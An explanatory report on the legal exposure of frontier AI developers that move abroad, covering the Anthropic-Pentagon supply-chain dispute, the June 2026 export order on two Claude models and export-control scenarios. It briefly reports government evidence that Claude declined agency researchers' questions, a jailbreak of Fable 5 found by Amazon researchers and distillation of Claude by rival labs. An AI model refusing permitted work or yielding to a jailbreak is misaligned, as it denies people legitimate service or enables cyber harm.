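# Moving frontier AI developers between countries: legal exposure, governance and neutral international structures

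## What moving an AI developer means, and why it became a live question

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic are all American. In 2026 some European politicians proposed that Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, should come to Europe. London's mayor wrote to the company after the US government barred it from defence contracts. Later in the year the government restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's best models for a few weeks, and an Austrian state secretary then wrote to the European Commission.

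Their letters raise a question that applies to any such company: whether moving to another country changes its legal obligations, its exposure to governments or its trustworthiness. Much the same question applies to the related idea that a developer should tie itself to an international non-profit or to a body that several states control. There is no general answer, because "moving" can mean several things. A developer's parts are in different places, and different laws may apply to each part.

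### The seven parts of a developer

For legal purposes, it helps to distinguish a developer's parent company, top management, staff, model weights and code, chips and data centres, capital, and customers. Anthropic's share offering in autumn 2026 made a good deal of information about each of these public.

The parent company is the legal entity at the top of the group. It exists under the law of one state, which sets its directors' duties and its shareholders' rights. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document US law requires before a public sale of shares, describes the parent as a Delaware public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

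Top management means the directors and senior executives, and the place where they actually make decisions. A registered address is poor evidence of where that is. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* points out that the "principal executive offices" in Anthropic's filing are a mail drop in downtown San Francisco that many start-ups use. Staff are a separate part because much of the skill of training large models stays with the people who have done it, and they may live far from the executives.

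Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them and the architecture's code can run the model. Because weights are files, a developer can copy them to another continent and keep the originals, so they are the only part of a developer that can exist in full in two countries at once.

Chips and data centres are harder to move, and a developer may not own them. Anthropic has committed to spend about $114.5 billion with Google, at least $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft on cloud computing over seven to ten years, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. It must pay for many portions of its computing agreements whether or not it uses them. Amazon and Google are also among Anthropic's largest shareholders, and all three cloud companies resell Claude to their own clients, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.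 A single American company can therefore own the chips a developer uses, hold shares in the developer and resell its models.

### Five kinds of move

A developer's home state is the country it starts from, and the host state is the country it moves to or expands into. Redomiciliation changes the country under whose law the parent company exists. On its own, it leaves everything else in place, including the engineers and data centres.

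Moving headquarters means moving top management to the host state, usually with some of the staff who work closely with them. The parent can remain a Delaware corporation, and a parent that redomiciles can keep its executives in California. Companies often do both, but the two moves have different legal effects.

A large foreign branch, often legally a subsidiary, adds staff in the host state, and perhaps managers for a region, without taking anything out of the home state. Whether the weights also go abroad depends on what access the company gives its staff there. Moving computing capacity means training or running models on chips in the host state. This requires a copy of the weights there, but the parent company, the management and the capital can all stay at home.

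A full split divides the developer into two companies with separate owners, managers, staff, computing capacity and customers. Each company has either a copy of the existing models or its own models. Only a full split affects all seven parts, and even then one of the two companies stays in the home state.

### Legal hooks and enforcement reach

A state can apply its law to a company only if some fact, called a legal hook, connects the two. Four legal hooks matter for AI developers.

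- Territory covers what stands or happens inside the state's borders, such as an office, a server or an employee at work.
- Nationality covers companies formed under the state's law and people who are its citizens, and it follows them abroad.
- Origin attaches to things. A state may claim control over an item made on its soil, or made elsewhere with its technology, after the item has left. US export law relies heavily on this hook.
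- Market covers sales. A company that offers its product to customers in a state comes under some of that state's rules wherever the company itself sits, and the EU's AI Act reaches foreign developers in this way.

Whether a rule is based on a company's location or its ownership can decide whether a sale is allowed. *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google have sold advanced AI to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, Chinese companies on a Pentagon list. US export controls apply to particular entities and places, and Singapore is not a restricted place. Anthropic's own terms are instead based on ownership, and they bar the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies from using its frontier models.

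A law that applies may still achieve little without enforcement reach, which is a state's practical ability to compel compliance through people, assets or suppliers it can act against. The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission, can demand documents from developers and request access to their models. Constantin notes that it has struggled to get that access, including to Anthropic's Mythos. The United States, by contrast, would keep its reach over Anthropic even if the parent became an Irish company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would still be American, and an order addressed to them could still interrupt Anthropic's supply of computing power.

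For each part, the table lists the fact that each hook depends on. The table applies to any home or host state, but it does not show whether a particular state has a law that uses the hook.

| Part | Territory | Nationality | Origin | Market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent company | Offices and assets in the state | Formation under the state's law | Little bearing | Group sells in the state |
| Top management | Place where directors live and decide | Citizenship of directors and executives | Little bearing | Little bearing |
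| Staff | Place of work | Citizenship or residence status | Controlled technology they receive or pass on | Little bearing |
| Weights and code | Servers that store a copy | Nationality of the holder or recipient | Place of training, and technology used | Model on offer to users in the state |
| Chips and data centres | Site of the buildings | Nationality of owner or cloud operator | Chip design and manufacturing technology | Computing services on sale in the state |
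| Capital | Bank accounts and stock exchange | Nationality of investors | Little bearing | Shares on offer to the public |
| Customers | Place of use | Citizenship, or state of incorporation | Controlled items they receive | Purchases, including by the government |

Redomiciliation directly changes only one cell, the parent company's nationality. Moving the headquarters changes much of the management row and some of the staff row. No move changes the origin column for a model that already exists, because moving cannot change where the company trained it or what it used to train it. A developer that keeps its American customers also remains exposed to US law through the market column.

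### The Pentagon dispute

The question became live because of a dispute over contract terms between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the account Anthropic gave in a court petition. According to that account, the department began using Claude in March 2025 under a government-specific usage policy, then insisted in September 2025 on having the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all but two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

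In late February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, pressed the demand, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, held to the two limits. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump told the rest of the government to stop using its tools. According to Prospect's *Trump’s Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026), no American company had received the label before, which usually goes to Chinese telecoms firms such as Huawei. The label allows the defence department to bar a supplier's products from its contracts and from its contractors' work on those contracts.

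Hegseth's determination of 3 March rested on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains how they differ. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code covers the risk that an "adversary" may compromise a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it.

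On 27 August 2026 a federal district court in California held that the designation under Section 3252, the narrower statute, was invalid and was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements about AI. The court issued a permanent injunction. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one.

The government argued before the D.C. Circuit that a model that refused to cooperate during active operations could lead to deaths. According to its evidence, Claude had declined to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation as a breach of its terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority found the government's concern reasonable and resolved ambiguities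 in FASCSA in its favour because national security was at stake. The majority read "otherwise manipulate" as not requiring malice. It treated the department's failure to follow the required pre-designation procedure as harmless, and held that a failed negotiation, not Anthropic's public advocacy, had prompted the designation. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that FASCSA requires malicious intent, as the other statute does.

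Government contractors' lawyers have been uneasy about how broad this reading is. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) is openly critical. It notes that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals the court cited, and asks whether a logistics firm that declines to send employees into a war zone without protection would now be a supply chain risk. The objection has some force, since almost any software supplier can alter its product and so "manipulate" it in the majority's sense. But whatever one thinks of the label, the department had a real operational worry, which a purchaser would normally be free to act on by simply buying elsewhere.

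The FASCSA exclusion remains in force, while the California injunction blocks the designation under Section 3252. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that on 18 November the administration urged the full court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question. Such petitions usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this one will probably succeed, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, though the dissent and the conflict with the California injunction also help Anthropic. The petition was still pending on 20 November.

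Being based abroad would almost certainly not have protected Anthropic under FASCSA. The words "any person" cover a supplier in London or Vienna as readily as one in San Francisco, and the power applies to what the US government and its contractors buy, so it belongs with customers and market in the table. A company can avoid it by giving up defence work, which is roughly what the designation imposes anyway. The wider commercial damage is harder to gauge. Anthropic puts its lost business at billions of dollars, but no court has tested that estimate. Microsoft said that its customers could go on using Anthropic's technology outside defence projects.

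### The invitations from Britain and Austria

Within days of the designation, the mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, wrote to Amodei. He praised the company's "steadfastness", offered a "stable, proportionate and pro-innovation environment", and wanted to discuss how Anthropic could "expand operations further" in the city. City AM's *Sadiq Khan invites Anthropic to move to London* presents the letter as an invitation to relocate, but the passages it quotes describe a large foreign branch. The British government also courted the company. Amodei responded to the designation by promising to challenge it in the American courts.

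The Austrian proposal followed a different event, a June 2026 order from the US Commerce Department that Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models. The department dropped the order in under three weeks. Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, then wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty. *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he urged Europeans to look together at the company's "strategic establishment and participation" in the EU, and suggested that Europe could offer it capital, a secure legal position and access to the European market.

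Pröll's phrase could mean a subsidiary in Vienna, a European shareholding in the company or a full redomiciliation, and these would have very different consequences. He did not say how it could happen, and he conceded that people would doubt whether it was possible, according to The Telegraph India. The letter is best read as part of a European argument about dependence on American technology. Earlier the same month, the Commission proposed laws to strengthen Europe's cloud, AI and semiconductor industries. No reply from the Commission has come to light, and Anthropic made no immediate comment.

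### Expansion abroad, with the parent at home

Anthropic has not called on AI companies to leave the United States. Some news aggregators attributed such a call to it, but the text was an opinion piece by the Garrison Center, a libertarian publisher of commentary. Anthropic has also kept its own parent company in the United States while expanding its foreign offices.

Part of that growth was under way before the dispute became public. In September 2025 Anthropic planned to triple its headcount outside the United States, with more than 100 of the new employees to be based in Dublin, London and Zurich, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to triple international headcount, add offices following latest funding round* (2025). The later announcements are therefore hard to read as an attempt to get away from the US government, although the dispute may have made the expansion larger or faster.

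In April 2026 Anthropic announced London office space for 800 staff, according to The National's *Anthropic expands in London as it looks beyond Pentagon dispute*. Its headquarters for Europe, the Middle East and Africa is in Dublin, where an expansion is to create 200 jobs. Gript, an Irish news site with little sympathy for EU regulation, expects Anthropic to deal with EU regulators through that office. The AI Act would apply to Anthropic's European sales with or without the Dublin office, but staff and premises there give the authorities a local contact. In October 2026 Anthropic opened an office in Singapore, its fifth in the Asia-Pacific region, and signed a memorandum with the government on AI safety and model evaluation. It gave no headcount or investment figure. OpenAI committed about $235 million and roughly 200 roles to its first applied AI lab outside the United States, which came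 to Singapore in May.

All of these are foreign branches. Each gives the host state a territorial basis for jurisdiction and some ability to enforce its laws, but none removes a basis for American jurisdiction. Anthropic's ties to the American capital market also grew much stronger. On 19 November 2026 its shares began trading on Nasdaq after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The seller was still the Delaware corporation.

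## How American export law reaches a developer and its models

The June 2026 order behind the Austrian letter was an export control. Such controls can still apply to a model after both it and its developer have left the United States. The regulations give the government jurisdiction over almost every proprietary American model, but few current rules require a licence to send one to a friendly state.

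### Items, exports and releases

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to "items", which include commodities, software and technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the statutory definition of "technology" as information necessary for the development, production or use of another item.

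An item can come under American jurisdiction, or be "subject to the EAR", on several grounds. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, which is part 734 of the regulations, lists them:

- The item is in the United States, even if it is only passing through.
- It is of US origin, wherever it is now.
- It comes from abroad but has more than a set share of controlled US content. The threshold is 25% of its value for most destinations and 10% for a small group of countries, and some items have no threshold.
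- It comes from abroad, but its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. This is the foreign direct product rule, which matters for models trained on American-designed chips.

An item subject to the EAR needs a licence only where the regulations separately require one for the particular item, destination, recipient or use. A model can therefore be subject to the EAR while its owner remains free to send it to most of the world without a licence.

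An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A re-export takes an item from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes its user or use within a single foreign country. A San Francisco company that sends model weights to a data centre in Dublin is exporting them. Sending them on from Dublin to Singapore is a re-export, and handing them to another company in Ireland is an in-country transfer.

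Sharing information with a foreign person can also count as an export, even if the information never leaves the country. A release occurs when a foreign person inspects an item and this reveals technology or source code, or when someone shares these with a foreign person in speech or writing. A release inside the United States is a deemed export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A release abroad to a national of a third country is a deemed re-export. US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, but an engineer on a temporary work visa does. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which people write and can read, but not object code, which machines run.

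Published material is outside the regulations. Unclassified technology or software counts as published if its owner has made it available to the public without restricting its further dissemination, for example by posting it on the internet. Results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish are also exempt. Some encryption software and files used to make firearms remain regulated even when published. A developer can therefore take its model weights largely out of export law without moving by posting them for anyone to download.

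### List entries and "is informed" letters

Most licence requirements come from the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). An entry applies to everyone who handles the item. BIS can also put an item in a temporary series, 0Y521, while it decides on a permanent classification.

BIS uses an "is informed" letter to tell one company, usually in private, that it now needs a licence for a stated export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American exporters of chips and chip-making equipment, naming particular Chinese customers, and has often followed them with public rules. The letters are quick because BIS can skip the public notice and comment that precede an ordinary regulation. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House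 committee in July 2026 that they also need no formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications (S&P Global, 2026).

### The control on model weights after May 2025

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put the weights of advanced models on the control list for the first time, as ECCN 4E091. It also extended the foreign direct product rule to weights trained abroad. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said would have stifled American innovation.

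The rule's current status is less clear than the announcement suggested. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown describes a policy of not enforcing it. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, likewise says that BIS does not currently enforce the weights entry. The regulations support the second description, since the text current to 7 April 2026 still contains the provision on foreign-trained weights, so the control is best described as dormant. This matters to anyone planning a move because an agency can drop a non-enforcement policy much faster than it can write a new rule.

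No replacement was known by mid-July 2026. Kessler told the committee that he expected more rules on frontier releases and pointed to President Trump's executive order of 2 June as the current framework. Under that order, developers can choose to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled items. The House passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending in late June.

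### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to apply for a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report. The requirement included deemed exports, so it also covered Anthropic's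 foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

He cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user" in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive capabilities gave some factual basis for invoking the second provision, but knows of no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreign person in every country.

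Americans could legally go on using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time and the order took effect at once, so the company switched the models off for everybody within hours. Checking customers' locations would not have helped, because the order barred access for a Canadian in Chicago but not for an American in Toronto. According to a customer's later court complaint, which TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* describes, the government gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to comply. Reddie suggests that the shutdown may also have had a political purpose. That is possible, but the criminal penalties for any wrong guess about a user's nationality were reason enough to switch the models off.

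The government's reasons came out piecemeal. Amazon researchers had reported a jailbreak, a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes the fullest version of the government's case, from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon", that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He presented the export control as a reluctant last resort. Kessler later testified that the government based the decision on its evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand.

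Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, it said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which involved asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic argued that nobody could release a new frontier model if the government applied the same standard to every developer. It agreed that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

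After two weeks of testing, Anthropic reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. In the one case where Fable 5 had shown how to exploit a flaw, every model the company tried could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. These were Anthropic's own tests of its own product. Kessler gave no details of the government's evaluation and said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce, was responsible for it. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

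More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to him on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice procedure that the Export Control Reform Act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. They also asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability and whether other developers would receive similar letters.

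### The lawsuit and the return of access

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company that builds litigation tools and is an Anthropic customer, sued the US government over the order. The company has Canadian developers who work from Canada, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. It told the federal court in Washington that losing Fable 5 had done it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm. One of its claims is that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

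The court never ruled on that claim. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion dropped the case after the government withdrew the order. Neither the government nor the next company to receive such a letter will have a precedent to rely on.

Access returned in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to its own foreign staff and to organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, and that the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

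On 30 June he withdrew the June controls on both models. He based this on BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before.

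At the same time, Anthropic promised to give government officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick had already mentioned a commitment to work on "protocols and standards and releases" in his letter of 26 June. It is unclear whether these promises were a formal condition of the withdrawal, but they are a large part of what changed between the two dates. Sobhan (2026) notes in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

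### Whether answering a prompt exports anything

The June order depended on a legal claim that BIS had not made before: that giving someone remote access to a model is an export of that model. When a user sends a prompt, the developer's servers run the model and send back an answer, but the weights stay on those servers.

The government's best argument is based on the model's output. Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop or use other items, and Rozenshtein reasons that a model's output can arguably qualify. For example, working code for attacking a power company's network might be information necessary to use controlled cyber equipment or software. If so, sending it to a foreign user is an export in the ordinary sense, even if the model's weights stayed in Virginia.

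The government could also point to distillation, in which a rival puts a very large number of questions to a model and trains its own model on the answers. This transfers part of the original's capability without transferring its weights. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of extracting capabilities from Claude by systematic querying. Commerce could also cite a December 2024 provision that requires the same authorisation for a licence key to controlled software as for the software. The key to an online model works similarly, although its holder never receives the software. And the D.C. Circuit, which would hear any appeal from the court where Legion sued, gave the government the benefit of the doubt in the FASCSA case.

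However, the regulations define a release as something that reveals technology or source code, and a Claude user does not see the code, weights or architecture. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which BIS said that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. It also answers the distillation argument by analogy with object code, which the regulations exclude from deemed exports even though a skilled programmer can work backwards from it to something like the source code. By the same reasoning, a chat with a model should not become a release merely because a rival might distil the answers.

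BIS's past practice supports the same conclusion. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software in the cloud is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on the BIS website in June and that industry has relied on them widely. The Remote Access Security Act also weakens the government's position, because the House would have had little reason to pass it if BIS already had the power to control remote access.

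A further defence is that a model on general sale counts as published. Harvard Law Review finds this plausible for Anthropic, but it looks weaker than the other objections. The public could buy the model's answers, but its weights stayed secret, and Anthropic's terms excluded some customers. The defence is stronger if the government is right that giving people access to Fable 5 releases it, because Anthropic would then have released it to hundreds of millions of people before the letter arrived.

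As worded, the current regulations favour the critics' position on ordinary prompts. The argument from outputs is sounder, but it supports a much narrower order. It could justify requiring a licence to send exploit code to a Russian agency, but it does little to justify stopping Legion's Canadian programmers from using Fable 5 to build software for lawyers. Lutnick did not say in his letter which controlled items the models' outputs would help anyone to develop or use. To defend a complete ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to separate dangerous outputs from harmless ones, a factual question the two sides never settled.

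Although the order's legal basis was doubtful, Anthropic complied the same evening. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary process. A developer with American staff, servers and shareholders will usually find it safer to obey such an order before negotiating over it.

The effect of a move depends on where the weights are, where the company trained them, and who works on them. The following cases assume a friendly host state, such as Ireland, and no sanctioned recipients.

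### Case 1: weights trained and kept in the United States

If the parent company becomes Irish and its executives move to Dublin, but the weights stay on American servers, the weights remain subject to the EAR because of both their location and their origin. The developer could keep serving most foreign customers without a licence under the rules that BIS enforces today, because BIS's older opinions treat remote use as outside export control and no enforced list entry covers the weights.

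Redomiciliation would add a complication. Under the EAR, a company that is not incorporated in the United States is a foreign person, so the parent would become one, and sending the weights from the American subsidiary to the parent's head office would be an export. Today that export would probably not need a licence, but under an order like the one of June 2026, the group would need one from the US government to share its model with its own management.

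The government could add controls in several ways, and the parent company's location would not prevent any of them. BIS could send another letter to the American subsidiary, enforce the dormant entry for model weights, or put advanced models in the temporary 0Y521 series, which Mayer Brown suggests as a way to give all developers the same thresholds. If Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act, BIS would also have clear authority over remote use, which would mostly settle the argument about prompts.

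### Case 2: the same weights copied abroad

If the developer copies the weights to a data centre in Dublin and runs the model there, making the copy is an export. The developer could probably do this today without a licence because the weights entry is dormant, so current rules restrict this move the least.

Under part 734, a company can store unclassified software or technology abroad without exporting it if the company encrypts it end to end to specified standards, gives no third party the means to decrypt it, and does not deliberately store it in an arms-embargoed country. This exemption covers only a backup, because running the model in Dublin would require decrypting the weights there, which would probably end the exemption.

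The copy in Dublin would remain of US origin indefinitely. Moving it to Singapore would be a re-export, and handing it to another Irish company would be an in-country transfer. Letting a Brazilian engineer in Dublin inspect the weights would be a deemed re-export, although BIS exempts many releases by a foreign company to its regular employees, with the easiest terms for nationals of certain allied countries. These classifications don't by themselves create a licence requirement, but the government could regulate any of these steps later.

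A new letter could impose a licence requirement on all of them at once, as the June letter did, but it could not easily bring the copy back to the United States. Part 734 defines controlled events as movements, releases and changes of user or use, which do not include simply holding an item. A copy already in Dublin when a letter arrived could therefore apparently stay there. However, if answering a prompt counted as a transfer, the developer might be able to keep the model but offer it to hardly anyone.

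The weights might also change status as the developer trained them further in Ireland. Content thresholds apply to foreign-made software that incorporates controlled American software, and they count only the controlled part. It is hard to say when a retrained model stops being an American item and becomes a foreign one with American content. The thresholds are percentages of monetary value, and there is no obvious way to price the part of a network that came from San Francisco.

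### Case 3: weights trained abroad on American-designed chips

A developer might avoid these problems by leaving the old weights behind and training a new model in Ireland, since the new model would not be of American origin. But the chips would almost certainly use American technology, so the foreign direct product rule could apply.

Under this rule, an item made outside the United States can be subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or that plant's essential equipment, is such a product. One version of the rule, in § 734.9(h), covers advanced computing chips, whatever their destination. A chip that a Taiwanese factory makes with American design software can therefore be subject to the EAR even if it never enters the United States.

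Export controls on a chip do not automatically cover what is computed with it. A dormant provision of the AI Diffusion Rule, § 734.9(l), was meant to extend them to model weights. It treats the computing hardware as a plant and the weights as the plant's product. If a developer abroad uses controlled chips to produce weights that meet the description in ECCN 4E091, the weights are subject to the EAR regardless of destination. A note to the provision adds models fine-tuned or compressed abroad.

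Since BIS does not enforce this provision, newly trained Irish weights are in a better position today than any American weights. However, training code or technical know-how brought from California keeps its US origin, and blending it into the new model may trigger the content thresholds. Other foreign direct product rules cover sales to Russia and to designated companies on the Entity List, the US blacklist of foreign parties. Some are broad enough that they might cover model weights, although they have mainly targeted chips and related equipment.

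The government could quickly change its position by enforcing § 734.9(l) against everyone, or by using § 734.9(a)(3), which lets BIS notify an individual company that its foreign-made items are subject to the EAR and need a licence. Such a notice has to rest on one of the rules in § 734.9, so it is somewhat useful to BIS that paragraph (l) is still in the printed text. But a court might well question how BIS could revive, for one company, a rule it had publicly promised to rescind.

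BIS could also take the simpler step of restricting the developer's next shipment of chips. This would not affect the finished model, but a frontier developer needs new hardware for each generation of models.

### Case 4: a foreign company that employs US citizens

The last case is a company formed in Austria, with its own weights and no American parent, that hires American researchers to work in Vienna. The EAR restrict US persons abroad only in particular activities. BIS lists work related to nuclear explosive devices, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and plants for chemical weapons precursors, together with certain military-intelligence uses and users. Training a general-purpose model for commercial sale is not on the list, so an American in Vienna may do it. The rules on US persons would apply, however, if that American helped a Chinese military-intelligence agency adapt the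 model.

If the researchers explain an American company's proprietary training methods to Austrian colleagues, that can be a release of American technology, whatever the researchers' citizenship. The regulations apply to oral exchanges abroad as well as in the United States. Most AI know-how currently requires no licence, though the former employer's trade-secret rights would be a separate problem.

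A foreign company also cannot avoid a future order by hiring Americans. US persons in the same foreign country may share controlled technology with each other only if no foreign person receives it. Their Austrian employer is a foreign person, so if BIS restricted a model as it did in June 2026, the American researchers might be allowed to see it even though the company was not.

The government would have to widen the list of restricted activities to stop Americans from working on foreign frontier models in general. It could try to do so by regulation, but the list now covers only weapons and military intelligence, so a rule against ordinary commercial research would face a serious challenge under the statute. A narrower rule on models with strong cyberattack capabilities would be easier to defend. To justify one, the government might argue, as it did in its June 2026 order, that a general-purpose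 model poses a military-intelligence risk.

An Austrian law protecting such work would be of limited help to the American researchers. Under § 734.12, anyone who complies with a foreign country's rules must still comply with the EAR. The United States could not easily arrest the researchers in Vienna, but it could prosecute them when they came home.

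## Whether an American developer could leave, and what it would cost

If a whole developer tried to leave the United States, the government could use powers that go well beyond export control. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* is a detailed argument that such a move would fail. Redwood, a non-profit that works on AI safety, has a demanding kind of departure in mind, one that removes the US government's leverage over the company. For that, the developer would have to take its chips, employees, money and intellectual property with it. The argument has four premises:

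- Advanced AI chips are controlled items, so the government can stop a developer from shipping them abroad.
- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president block transactions that involve a foreign interest.
- A developer cannot stay at the frontier without assets that are in the United States.
- The White House, security officials, Congress and the public would want to prevent the move.

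Neither power needs a vote in Congress. Redwood Research considers nationalisation legally harder because the parts of the Defense Production Act that would have allowed it have expired. The argument is strong on money and future chips but weaker on model weights and gradual moves.

### Chips, weights and rented computers

A developer that moved its own chips from Texas to Ireland would be exporting them even without a sale, so the government could require a licence. Smuggling would not be an alternative. As Redwood Research points out, smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, whereas a frontier developer would need to move millions, most of them from data centres that the government can easily monitor.

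Even with a licence, Anthropic could not ship most of the chips it uses, because other companies own them. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. A developer in this position would have to leave its present chips behind and find new ones. Redwood Research expects the government to threaten to cut chip manufacturers off from American equipment and software if they supplied that developer. Moving would not give Anthropic a new supplier, either. *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* (NDTV Profit) reports that the company told investors it depends on advanced chipmaking in Taiwan, particularly at TSMC.

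Redwood Research also says that taking intellectual property such as model weights abroad would be illegal. But sending a copy to a friendly country is probably legal while the export control on weights remains dormant. A new order could take effect immediately, though, so a developer would have to send the copy before a dispute began.

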